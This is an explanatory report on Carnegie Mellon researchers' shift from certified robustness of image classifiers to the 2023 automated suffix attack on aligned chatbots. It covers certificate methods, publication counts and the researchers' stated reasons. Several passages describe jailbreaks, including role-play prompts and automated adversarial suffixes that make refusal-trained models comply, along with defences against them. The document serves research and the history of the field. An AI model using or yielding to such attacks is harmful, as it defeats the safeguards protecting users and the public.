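# Why Carnegie Mellon's certified-robustness researchers turned to attacking aligned language models

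## Who were these researchers, and what did they prove about image classifiers?

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to prove that small changes to a model's input cannot change its output. Most of the early work dealt with image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". Between 2017 and 2021, two groups at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), one around Zico Kolter and one around Matt Fredrikson, produced several of the field's best-known methods. But in July 2023, Kolter and Fredrikson, with Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and others, published an automated attack on chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests.

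### Adversarial examples

A neural network receives a picture as a list of numbers that record how bright each pixel is. It computes a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest score. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network labelled correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every picture and every network they tried, and it was usually too faint for a person to notice. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every picture in one altered set an ostrich.

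They named these inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that someone alters on purpose to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. The networks still correctly classified many handwritten digits under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly make them out, but much smaller changes chosen by optimisation fooled them every time. In what researchers call transfer, a change computed against one network often fooled another, even one trained on a separate set of images.

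In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples work because networks behave, over short distances, much like linear functions. Changing one pixel slightly has little effect, but thousands of slight changes that all push the score the same way add up. This explanation led to an attack that needs little computation. The attacker uses the gradient to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel increases the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. The paper also suggested a defence called adversarial training, in which developers generate such images during training and teach the network to label them correctly.

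### What an attacker may do

Calling a classifier "robust" means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to test or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for another. Success may mean causing any wrong label or one particular wrong label. A maker of antivirus software, for instance, worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and hardly at all about the reverse.

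The main distinction in what attackers know is between white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and can compute gradients, and black-box attackers, who can at most send inputs and see outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case. They borrow the principle from cryptography, where designers keep the keys secret but assume the enemy knows the algorithm.

For images, researchers usually limit the attacker's changes with a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input. The ball of radius ε around a picture x contains every x + Δ for which the size of Δ, written ‖Δ‖, is at most ε. Two ways of measuring size are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an ℓ∞ ball allows the attacker to alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared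 changes), so an ℓ2 ball allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

Nobody in the field seems to have believed that real attackers stay inside norm balls. Carlini and colleagues call the assumption "highly limited" but defend it as precise enough for careful work. They argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. The reverse does not follow, since a model that withstands tiny changes may still be easy to fool in other ways. The CMU researchers acknowledged this limit from the start. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) closed by pointing out that specially made glasses had fooled face recognition software and that plain rotations had fooled image classifiers. Neither attack fits in a small ℓ∞ ball. Wong and Kolter thought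 much work remained on deciding which changes a classifier should withstand.

### Surviving attacks and carrying a proof

Most defences of the period were empirical. Their inventors ran the known attacks and, when these failed, reported the defence as robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless. An attack that follows the gradient fails against such a defence, even though adversarial examples still exist. If a defence passed the picture through a clean-up step with no usable gradient, for example, the three researchers ran that step as normal but computed gradients as if it left the picture unchanged. With such techniques they broke six of the seven defences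 completely and the seventh in part, while keeping to the limits that each defence's inventors had set.

Adversarial training, which is also an empirical defence, held up fairly well. But the episode showed that defenders are at a disadvantage, because they have to rule out every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet, while an attacker needs only one that works. Wong and Kolter called this situation "untenable" for uses where a single mistake could have serious consequences, and they gave it as their reason for wanting proofs.

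A robustness certificate is a proof that no change inside a stated set, usually a norm ball, alters a classifier's answer on a given input. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and has unlimited computing power. It covers only that input and the changes in that set, and it does not show that the answer is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius.

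Exact certification methods existed before the CMU work. They determine with certainty whether an adversarial example lies within the ball, but the computation they require grows very rapidly with the size of the network. The CMU methods were conservative, meaning that they sometimes failed to certify a safe input, but they ran fast enough to be useful.

### The people

Kolter earned a doctorate at Stanford in 2010 and spent two years at MIT before joining CMU, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Zico Kolter*. As an assistant professor, Kolter described the group in a biography as working on machine learning, optimisation and control, with applications in energy systems. Kolter was also chief scientist of AI research at the Bosch Center for AI, the German engineering company's research arm, which paid for much of the group's work.

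Eric Wong began research with Kolter in 2012, on a problem in molecular energy, and also worked on software security at CERT, according to Siebel Scholars' *Eric Wong*. The same profile describes an internship at Bosch, where he tried to make car cameras and fuel injection controllers harder to fool. The pair came to adversarial examples from mathematical optimisation. In ML Anthology's publication list, *Wong, Eric*, the entry just before their first certificate is a 2017 paper on solving convex optimisation problems quickly. Their entries for 2019 and 2020 include a new kind of attack on image classifiers and a faster form of adversarial training, as well as proofs. Jeremy Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld, both at CMU, wrote the 2019 paper on randomized smoothing with Kolter, and a Bosch grant supported Cohen.

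Fredrikson came from security research and worked on attacks, privacy and explaining model decisions. Fredrikson wrote the 2021 certificate paper with Klas Leino and Zifan Wang. Wang reports finishing a doctorate in 2023 under the joint supervision of Fredrikson and Anupam Datta. The two groups knew each other, since Fredrikson sat on the committee, chaired by Kolter, for Wong's 2020 thesis, *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks*. According to the bibliography dblp, Kolter, Fredrikson and Wang later co-authored the 2023 attack on chatbots, but Wong, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Leino did not.

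### Convex relaxation

Wong and Kolter's certificate covers a picture and all the altered pictures in the norm ball around it. Running every one of them through the network would produce a collection of scores, and if the correct label had the top score everywhere in that collection, no attack inside the ball could work. The exact methods are slow because they search this collection exactly, and it has an irregular, dented shape. Wong and Kolter therefore enclosed it in a larger convex shape, one without dents, which a computer can search efficiently. If even the worst point of the larger shape gives the correct label, so does every point of the true collection. If the worst point gives a wrong label, the method issues no certificate, because it cannot determine whether that point comes from a real picture or lies in the added space.

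The padding comes from the network's ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. If a unit's input can lie anywhere from −1 to 2 as the picture varies over the ball, the graph of its output is a bent line, flat at zero for negative inputs and then rising to 2. The relaxation replaces that line with a filled triangle whose corners are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). An input of 0, which should give an output of 0, can now give anything from 0 to two thirds. Units whose input never crosses zero need no padding.

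Once every bend has become a triangle, finding the worst case is a linear program, a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints. The program minimizes the correct label's score minus a rival label's score. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the picture is certified. Solving a linear program for every picture and rival would take far too long, so Wong and Kolter used duality. Every linear program has a partner problem, and any valid solution to the partner, even a poor one, gives a guaranteed lower limit for the original. They showed that the partner problem has the form of a neural network, almost the same as the one programmers already use to compute gradients. A single backward pass through it gives the limit if the bounds on each unit's input are already known. The method computes those bounds layer by layer in the same way, and this step takes the most computation.

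The bound can be lowered using gradients, so it can also serve as the training goal. While ordinary training reduces the error on the training pictures, Wong and Kolter reduced an upper bound on the worst error anywhere in the balls around those pictures. This mattered in practice because the bounds are tightest, and so most useful, for networks trained this way.

Their first version was practical only for fairly small, simple networks. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, extended it to networks with skip connections, shortcuts between layers that most modern designs use. They also used random projections to estimate the terms that took the most computation, so that computation grew in proportion to the number of units instead of its square.

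### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, stopped trying to analyse the inside of the network. They took any classifier, called the base classifier, and built a new one on top of it. The new classifier makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, asks the base classifier to label them all and returns the most common label. Others had already used this idea for certification, with guarantees that undersold how robust the result was. Cohen and colleagues found the best guarantee that the votes alone can support:

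R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius, meaning that no change with an ℓ2 norm smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. σ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise added separately to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). p_A is the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p.

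With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) ≈ −1.28. The difference is about 2.56, and multiplying by σ/2 = 0.25 gives R ≈ 0.64. On the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, an attacker limited to this radius could change one pixel value by about 163 levels, or a hundred values by about 16 each. If p_A were 0.99 and p_B were 0.01, the radius would rise to about 1.16. More noise would also raise R if the probabilities stayed the same, but heavier noise generally changes them by making the pictures harder to recognise.

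The proof relies on the fact that when an attacker shifts the picture, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it but still overlaps much of the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier, among all those that would vote as observed on the old cloud, would lose the most votes for the leading label on the new one. That classifier divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even in this worst case, the leading label keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where δ is the shift and Φ turns a point back into a probability. In the worked case, that share falls to one half when ‖δ‖ reaches 0.64. Beyond this distance, there is a base classifier that fits the observed votes but whose majority changes on the new cloud, so no better formula is possible without looking inside the network.

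Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate is statistical. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label and another 100,000 to estimate a safe lower limit for p_A. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a given certificate was wrong. The guarantee covers the voting procedure, not the network inside it. But the method assumes nothing about how the network works, so it can be applied to a network of any size.

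### Lipschitz bounds

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) returned to analyzing the network's internals, using a much simpler tool than convex relaxation. They used a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. If the bound for a label's score is K, moving the picture by a distance ε can change that score by at most Kε.

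Suppose the network gives "cat" a score of 5 and its closest rival, "dog", a score of 2, and K is 2 for both. Within a radius of 0.5, the cat score can drop by at most 1 and the dog score can rise by at most 1. That leaves them at 4 and 3, so the answer is certified. At a radius of 1, they could end up at 3 and 4, so the answer is no longer guaranteed. Leino and colleagues built this check into the network as an extra label, written ⊥, meaning "cannot certify". Its score is the highest that any rival could effectively reach against the leading label within the radius. When ⊥ scores highest, the network gives no ordinary answer. ⊥ is never the correct label during training, so ordinary training methods penalize the network for choosing it and push it towards answers it can certify.

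The method finds K by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a change passing through it. For an ordinary network the product is too large to be useful, and earlier researchers had concluded that networks needed a separate, tighter bound around each picture. Leino and colleagues proved that if such local bounds can certify a classifier on some finite set of pictures, then another classifier exists that a single global bound can certify on the same pictures. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find that classifier, though their experiments were encouraging. The global bound is faster to use because the method computes it only once, after training, and each certificate then takes little more computation than running the network.

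The calculation of the stretch factors is a weak point because it uses a repeated approximation. Leino and colleagues note that it has to run until it converges before anyone relies on the certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) adopts their approach but replaces this calculation, on the ground that it is not guaranteed to give a true upper bound. The theorem is unaffected, but a certificate can be wrong if the stretch factors used to compute it are too low.

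### Aligned language models and jailbreaks

In 2023, Kolter, Fredrikson and Wang helped to attack language models, which are neural networks trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next small piece of text. A model fresh from this training will continue almost anything, including a request for instructions to build a weapon. Developers therefore train it further, typically starting with sample conversations in which the assistant answers helpfully and turns down harmful requests. Then, in a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that this second model scores highly. If people prefer refusals to dangerous requests, the language model becomes more likely to refuse them.

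Here, an aligned language model is one trained in this way to refuse requests for harmful content. In AI safety, "aligned" often refers more broadly to whether a system's goals match what people want. Refusal is a learned tendency. The training makes some continuations likely and others unlikely, without adding a separate rule that forbids an answer.

A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned language model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. People wrote most of the early ones by hand, for example by asking the model to play a character who has no rules. A jailbreak is also an adversarial example, except that it produces a forbidden answer instead of a wrong label, and much of the older vocabulary still applies. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses the same terms to classify attackers by their knowledge,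 from white-box to black-box. The norm ball is harder to apply, because a chatbot user can type anything.

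## When did the work change, and what reasons did the researchers give?

Kolter published much less new work on certificates after October 2022, nine months before the attack on chatbots. Fredrikson kept up his work on certificates into 2024 while also working on language models. In 2023 both researchers published reasons why hardly anyone used defences like theirs, and Kolter argued that attacks on language models would come to matter. Neither seems to have explained in print why they moved from certificates to attacking language models, so this report relies heavily on the dates of their papers.

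### Counting Kolter's papers

The bibliography dblp lists conference papers separately from preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of formal publication. Its page *J. Zico Kolter* lists 120 conference papers from 2019 to 2024. The table below groups them by topic, based on their titles. "Certification" includes Lipschitz bounds and verification, which means proving that a trained network has a stated property. "Other robustness" includes adversarial training and attacks on anything but language models. The last column counts certification preprints by the year they first appeared.

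| Year | Conference papers | Certification | Other robustness | Language-model attack or defence | Everything else | New certification preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| 2020 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 2021 | 26 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 17 | 4 |
| 2022 | 17 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| 2023 | 26 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 2024 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 1 |

Some titles are hard to categorize. A 2021 paper on "adversarially robust learning" for power grids is counted under "everything else," and a 2023 paper on a classifier with extra classes for detecting attacks is counted under "other robustness." Someone else sorting the titles might change a count by one or two.

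The change in 2023 affected only one part of Kolter's large and varied research. Certification was never his main subject and accounted for 13 of his 74 conference papers from 2019 to 2022. The share of robustness work of any kind was at its highest in 2020, when it made up just under half of his papers.

The preprint column also shows a later and sharper decline than the conference column. New preprints on certification held steady at four a year through 2022 and then dropped to one, while conference papers peaked in 2021 and declined gradually. The preprints are better evidence of when the work changed, because conferences publish months after the work is done, sometimes more than a year. The last 2022 preprint dates from October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

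That timing fits the view that chatbots drew Kolter away from certification, but the numbers are small. One collaborator, Huan Zhang, co-authored six of the ten certification preprints from 2021 to 2024, including the only ones from 2023 and 2024, so the count may reflect Zhang's career as much as Kolter's interests.

The suffix attack does not appear in the conference columns because dblp lists it only as a preprint. By the end of 2024, three related preprints had followed: one on reading and steering a model's internal activity, one on a defence called circuit breakers, and one on a benchmark for harmful behaviour by AI agents. Including these, attacks and defences for language models make up only about five of Kolter's 66 preprints from 2023 and 2024, so they did not replace certification by volume. Most of the growth came from work that has little to do with attackers, such as shrinking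 language models, filtering training data and speeding up image generators.

### What Kolter's group did before 2023

Some of the group's later certification work extended the earlier methods to new threats. In 2020 Kolter and colleagues used randomized smoothing against an attacker who corrupts the labels in the training data, and published a version of the method for classifiers that someone else had already trained. Another paper that year, with Wong, gave provable performance limits for a network that estimates how much fuel an engine injects. From 2021 the group shifted its emphasis to verification and developed a series of faster and tighter ways to bound a network's outputs.

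The researchers were already publishing attacks alongside their proofs before July 2023, when they changed their target to aligned language models. In 2019, the year of the randomized smoothing paper, Kolter's other three robustness papers at conferences all presented attacks. One fooled a classifier with a sticker on the camera lens, another used music to disrupt a voice assistant's wake-word detector, and the third, Wong's, measured changes to an image in a way that no ordinary norm ball captures. In 2021 Kolter co-wrote an attack for cases where the attacker sees only the final label and can send few queries. A 2022 paper adapted branch and bound, a search technique used for verification, into a stronger attack on image classifiers.

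Most of the remaining papers were unrelated to robustness against attackers. One long-running line of work was about deep equilibrium models, networks that compute their output by solving an equation for a stable point instead of passing the input through a fixed stack of layers. Other papers were about games of hidden information, fluid simulation, reinforcement learning and predicting a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data.

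None of Kolter's 2022 titles mentions language models, but several from March to July 2023 do. In March, Kolter and colleagues posted *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, a defence for systems that process text. In June they posted a method for pruning large language models (removing parameters so the models need less computing power to run) and a study of language models as components in ordinary prediction tasks. They posted the suffix attack in July. The group was taking up language models for several purposes at once, and its first paper on protecting language software came four months before its first attack on chatbots. This is better evidence that the group was drawn to language models in general than that it planned to abandon certificates.

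### Fredrikson and Wong

For Fredrikson, by contrast, certification was a fairly recent and growing interest when the chatbot attack came out. The dblp page *Matt Fredrikson* lists ten conference papers for 2019 and 2020, on fairness, privacy, explanation and software security, and none on certification. His first certification preprint appeared in February 2020. Three of his nine conference papers in 2021 were on certification, as were two of his three in 2023.

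The two lines of work also shared people. In January 2023 Fredrikson posted a paper, with co-authors including Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, on certifying classifiers for ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs used as a standard test. Six months later Zou, Wang, Fredrikson and a fourth author posted the first version of the suffix attack. In October 2023 Fredrikson, Wang, Leino and Kai Hu posted a further improvement to their certificates, which appeared at a conference in 2024. By then, after a year in which the same few people did both kinds of work, the balance had shifted towards language models. Fredrikson's other three conference papers in 2024 all concerned attacks on these models or defences for them.

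Wong had moved away from certificates much earlier. After the two 2018 papers, ML Anthology lists only one more certificate for image classifiers, a 2022 method against attacks that cover part of the image with a patch. dblp also lists the fuel-injection paper and a 2021 preprint on verification. The work in between was mostly on adversarial training and on choosing more realistic sets of changes to defend against. In 2023, three of Wong's ten publications dealt with hostile prompts: one on searching for them automatically, one on jailbreaking chatbots in about twenty queries, and SmoothLLM, a defence. Neither Kolter nor Fredrikson co-wrote any of them.

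Wong therefore turned to language models in the same year, with different co-authors. If events inside Kolter's or Fredrikson's group were the only cause, the shared timing would be a coincidence.

### The reasons in the attack paper

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson, contains the fullest statement from the time of the change, at the end of its introduction. They write that the best defences against adversarial examples in vision are "almost never used in practice" because they take too much computation, noticeably lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and usually protect only against a narrowly defined attack.

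Their examples of these unused defences are a well-known form of adversarial training and two certification methods, the randomized smoothing of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter and the Lipschitz-bound networks of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. Three of the four authors had helped invent these certification methods, which makes the complaint unusually frank for an introduction and harder to dismiss than the same complaint from a rival.

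Of these reasons, narrowness applies to both methods. Heavy computation is a fair criticism of randomized smoothing, which uses many thousands of noisy copies of each picture, but a weaker criticism of the Lipschitz-bound networks, whose certificates take little computation.

All three objections in the passage were already known when the researchers published their certificates. Wong and Kolter had conceded in 2017 that small norm balls leave out attacks such as rotation, and the 2019 paper had made the drawbacks of smoothing plain. Since these objections did not stop the work in 2019 or 2021, they cannot by themselves explain why it slowed in 2023. They may explain why the researchers were ready to try something else once it came along.

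The authors also use the passage for a different purpose, to discuss the future of alignment training. They reason that if attacks on language models follow the same course as attacks on vision systems, patching a finished model will keep failing, and developers should look for "rigorous wholesale alternatives". They base that forecast on the failure of vision defences. Their reason for developing the attack itself is more ordinary. People had to write jailbreaks by hand, and earlier attempts to automate the job had mostly failed.

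Kolter presented the work that summer at a workshop on adversarial machine learning. The abstract for his presentation, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, describes the method and a planned discussion of what it may mean for the robustness of language models. It does not mention leaving an earlier line of work, and the attached biography still describes a large focus on "more robust and rigorous methods in deep learning".

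### "I thought I was finally out"

In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) told AI safety researchers that he had worked on adversarial attacks for quite a while and had thought he was "finally out", but was dragged back to the subject.

The line is a joke adapted from *The Godfather Part III*, and Kolter used it to warm up the room before a live demonstration, so he may not have meant it literally. Taken literally, it means that he had left robustness before there were chatbots to attack, and that we need to explain both why he left and why he returned.

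Kolter's publication list only partly supports this. Papers on robustness of all kinds fell from nearly half of his conference papers in 2020 to about a third in 2021 and a quarter in 2022, so the decline began before ChatGPT appeared. But between May 2022 and the attack in July 2023, he never went more than about four months without a new robustness preprint under his name. Co-authorship can be light work for a senior researcher, and he may well have felt that the subject was behind him while students and collaborators carried on. That is a guess, which the list can neither confirm nor rule out.

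Later in the same talk, Kolter gave something closer to a reason. Asked what to do about the attacks, he said that researchers had been trying to fix the same problem in vision for ten years and that "we have not made progress or at least very much progress". Defences exist, he said, but they degrade a model's performance so much that "no one makes that trade-off".

Kolter's complaint was mainly about the tradeoffs of defenses, and he said that whether to defend a system was "a matter of economics". He gave the example of ChatGPT, which for a while seemed to start answering the hostile prompts and then stop. He suspected that OpenAI had added a moderation model and later removed it because it interfered with normal use, though he said he could not confirm this.

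At that point Kolter discussed filters, rewording the user's prompt, and adversarial training as remedies, but not certificates. His verdict on ten years of vision research presumably covers certificates too, since he had spent much of that time on them, though he did not single them out. Anyone citing Kolter for the claim that certificates had stalled has to combine the December talk with the July paper.

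Kolter's reason for coming back was his concern about language models inside larger systems that read text from strangers. He admitted that a chatbot explaining how to hotwire a car was not a big deal, but he argued that researchers needed to start investing heavily in defences for these larger systems and should not give up. This was the clearest reason anyone in the group gave in 2023 for working on language models.

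### A defence of certification, three months later

Fredrikson and Wang did not fully share this pessimism. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, October 2023), they and their co-authors wrote that certified defences "are not widely adopted" and that their practical impact was unclear, but argued that the research was worth continuing. (ℓp is the general name for the family of norms that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞.) They used the suffix attack as an example of why robustness matters.

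Unlike Kolter, they saw a good deal of progress, because certification had gone from toy problems to ImageNet. Their arguments also answer the July paper's three objections almost one by one, though they may not have been responding to that passage.

They conceded that certification can take a lot of computing time. Certifying even a small network can take up to five minutes per picture if it wasn't trained for certification, and smoothing methods are so slow that they are usually tested on just 1% of ImageNet's validation pictures. They proposed building certification into training, as Leino and colleagues had done, so that a fast, simple check would be enough afterwards.

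Their theoretical result on accuracy assumes that any two pictures with different correct labels lie at least 2ε apart. Under that assumption, there is a function that labels every picture correctly, keeps the same answer within a radius of ε around each one, and has a Lipschitz bound that makes this robustness easy to certify. The loss of accuracy seen in practice is therefore not inevitable in principle. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a function, and people who deploy models have to use the networks that training produces.

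Mangal and colleagues addressed the narrowness of attack models by calling norm-ball robustness a minimum requirement for models in security-critical settings. They added that researchers can sometimes reuse the methods for other changes, for example by bounding the angle of a rotation instead of the change in each pixel. They accepted that norm balls do not directly cover the addition of gibberish strings to a text, the kind of change the suffix attack makes.

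Their advice to certify during training is also hard to apply to a chatbot that a company has already trained at great expense. The paper deals mostly with classifiers and contains no plan for certifying language models. It is good evidence that Fredrikson, Wang and Leino still believed in certificates for images in late 2023, which counts against any account in which the whole team gave up on them.

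### Recollections from 2026

By June 2026 Kolter and Fredrikson were describing their work as more continuous. They had founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them and sells software to protect them. In *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Fredrikson said the company grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon, where the two had "spent over a decade" studying vulnerabilities in deep learning.

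The dates support this for Fredrikson, who posted a paper on attacking image classifiers with Nicolas Papernot and others in November 2015, according to dblp. Kolter's work on adversarial examples seems to have begun with the 2017 certificate, so a decade is generous in his case. More importantly, both presented their careers as one long study of how models fail, and neither described a switch away from certifying image classifiers. But people who sell security have an obvious interest in presenting their expertise this way, and the interview took place three years after the events, so it deserves less weight than what they wrote in 2023.

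Kolter said that provably ruling out attacks on AI agents was a good goal, but compared it to software with no bugs and did not expect to get there soon. He preferred a better balance between usefulness and security. Fredrikson recalled that before working on AI, he had worked on writing code whose security an algorithm could check. He was hopeful that AI systems would now write such code for people who found it too laborious. His hope was about verifying ordinary programs that AI writes, not the AI itself.

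*Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a retrospective by Zou, Wang and colleagues on Gray Swan's website, credits the 2023 attack with bringing "renewed attention" to adversarial robustness. "Renewed" implies that interest had faded, which fits Kolter's joke about being out. The wording may also be promotional, since the attack paper is the best-known work by the company's founders.

### The explanations that nobody gave

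Two of the four possible explanations have some support in the researchers' own words. Kolter and the July paper both describe a decade of defences that people did not use, and Kolter gave the spread of language models as a reason to care about attacks again. But none of the researchers said outright that either of these led them to change their work.

In these papers and talks, no researcher attributes the change to either of the other two possible causes, access to computing power and moves of students and staff. A September 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Universal Jailbreaks with Zico Kolter, Andy Zou, and Asher Trockman*, discussed the motivation for the attack. Its published notes mention running the search on several graphics processors, but as a technical detail.

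This omission is weak evidence that computing power and people didn't matter, because researchers rarely use an introduction to explain that they had the right hardware or that a particular student joined the group, even when that made a project possible. Evidence on both has to come from what the attack needed to run, which models were open to download in early 2023, and who was working where.

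## Had certificates stopped improving?

At one standard setting, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% in 2019 to 71% in 2022, and Kolter co-authored both results. Those scores are hard to reconcile with his complaint in December 2023 that ten years of work on vision had brought little or no progress. If slow progress drove the researchers away from certificates, it was probably in the proofs themselves or in getting anyone to use them.

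Certified accuracy is easy to misread because it depends on the dataset, the norm and the radius, and developers can often raise it by accepting more mistakes on ordinary pictures. It needs to be read next to clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures that the same classifier labels correctly. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 labels, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The other common test, CIFAR-10, consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes.

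### Smoothing on ImageNet

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At radius 1.0 the figures fell to 37% and 57%, and at radius 3.0 to 12% and 44%. An earlier smoothing method had certified only 16% at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 33%, and no other kind of certificate then worked on full-size ImageNet pictures.

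Over the next three years, other groups found better ways to train the base classifier, but the gains were fairly small. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) lists the results up to that point. Adding adversarial training had raised the score at radius 0.5 to 56% by the end of 2019, with 65% clean accuracy. The best method from 2020 reached 57%, with 68% clean accuracy, and a 2022 conference paper did not raise the score further. In the spring of 2022, this benchmark appeared to have stalled.

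Carlini and colleagues, who included Kolter and two others at Carnegie Mellon, then certified 71.1% at the same radius, 14 points above the previous best. Their clean accuracy was 82.8%. They tested 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, so sampling error could move the certified figure by about three points either way.

Their method starts, as before, by adding noise of variance σ² to the picture. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, removes the noise in a single pass, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The program repeats this 10,000 times per picture and puts the votes into the 2019 formula. Since the formula works for any base classifier, adding a denoiser does not change the proof. The only adjustment is to match the noise to the diffusion model's schedule. At each step, the model is trained on pictures scaled down by √α with noise of variance 1 −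 α added, so the researchers picked the step at which (1 − α)/α equals σ². They wrote that the approach "requires no new technical ideas".

Comparison with an earlier paper shows that the improvement came from better models. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), which Kolter also co-wrote, had the same structure but used a specially trained denoiser. It certified 33% of ImageNet at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 60%. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues replaced its parts with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and a 305-million-parameter classifier, both of which other people had trained for other purposes. The certified score more than doubled with the same certificate.

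Size and outside data were only part of the explanation. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 0.5, a classifier pretrained on a larger set of images certified 63.0% (clean 88.1%), and one trained on CIFAR-10 alone certified 55.7% (clean 83.8%). After further training on denoised images, the second classifier reached 63.8% (clean 85.9%) without any outside data. The denoiser's training also mattered a good deal. With noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of the denoised images if the denoiser had been trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% if it had been trained on the full range, as diffusion models normally are.

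The method did worse at large radii, which require heavy noise. Carlini and colleagues suspected that under heavy noise the diffusion model adds content that wasn't in the original, so the classifier receives a clean image of the wrong thing. At ℓ2 radius 3.0 on ImageNet, their certified accuracy was 13.1% (clean accuracy 60.0%), compared with 23.4% (clean 49.8%) for the best earlier result. Later work has partly fixed this. At radius 2.0, *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) raised certified accuracy from the 2022 figure of 29.5% to 39.4% by adjusting only 1% of the classifier's parameters. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors.

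### Lipschitz networks at a smaller radius

Fredrikson's group was trying to certify models on ImageNet without smoothing's drawbacks, the small chance of a false certificate and the very large number of model runs. In January 2023, Hu, Zou and colleagues certified 35.0% of ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), with 45.6% clean accuracy, in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. To their knowledge, nobody had reported a certificate with no chance of error on ImageNet before. They could check all 50,000 validation pictures in less than a minute.

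Their main advance was in the network's design. Many modern networks consist of blocks that add their input x to the output g(x) of a small subnetwork. If g can stretch a change by at most K, the block can stretch it by at most 1 + K. The true stretch is usually smaller, because it reaches 1 + K only when the changes in x and g(x) point in the same direction. Since the method multiplies the bounds of all the blocks together, a small overestimate in each one makes the bound for a deep network far too loose. Hu and colleagues made g linear, so that x + g(x) is a single linear operation whose stretch they could estimate directly, and put the nonlinear steps between the blocks.

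They also changed the training goal to push each picture away from all rival labels at once. The 2021 version pushed it away from only the closest rival, which keeps changing when there are many labels, so one round of training could undo the progress of the previous one. The certificate was still the check Leino and colleagues built into their networks in 2021.

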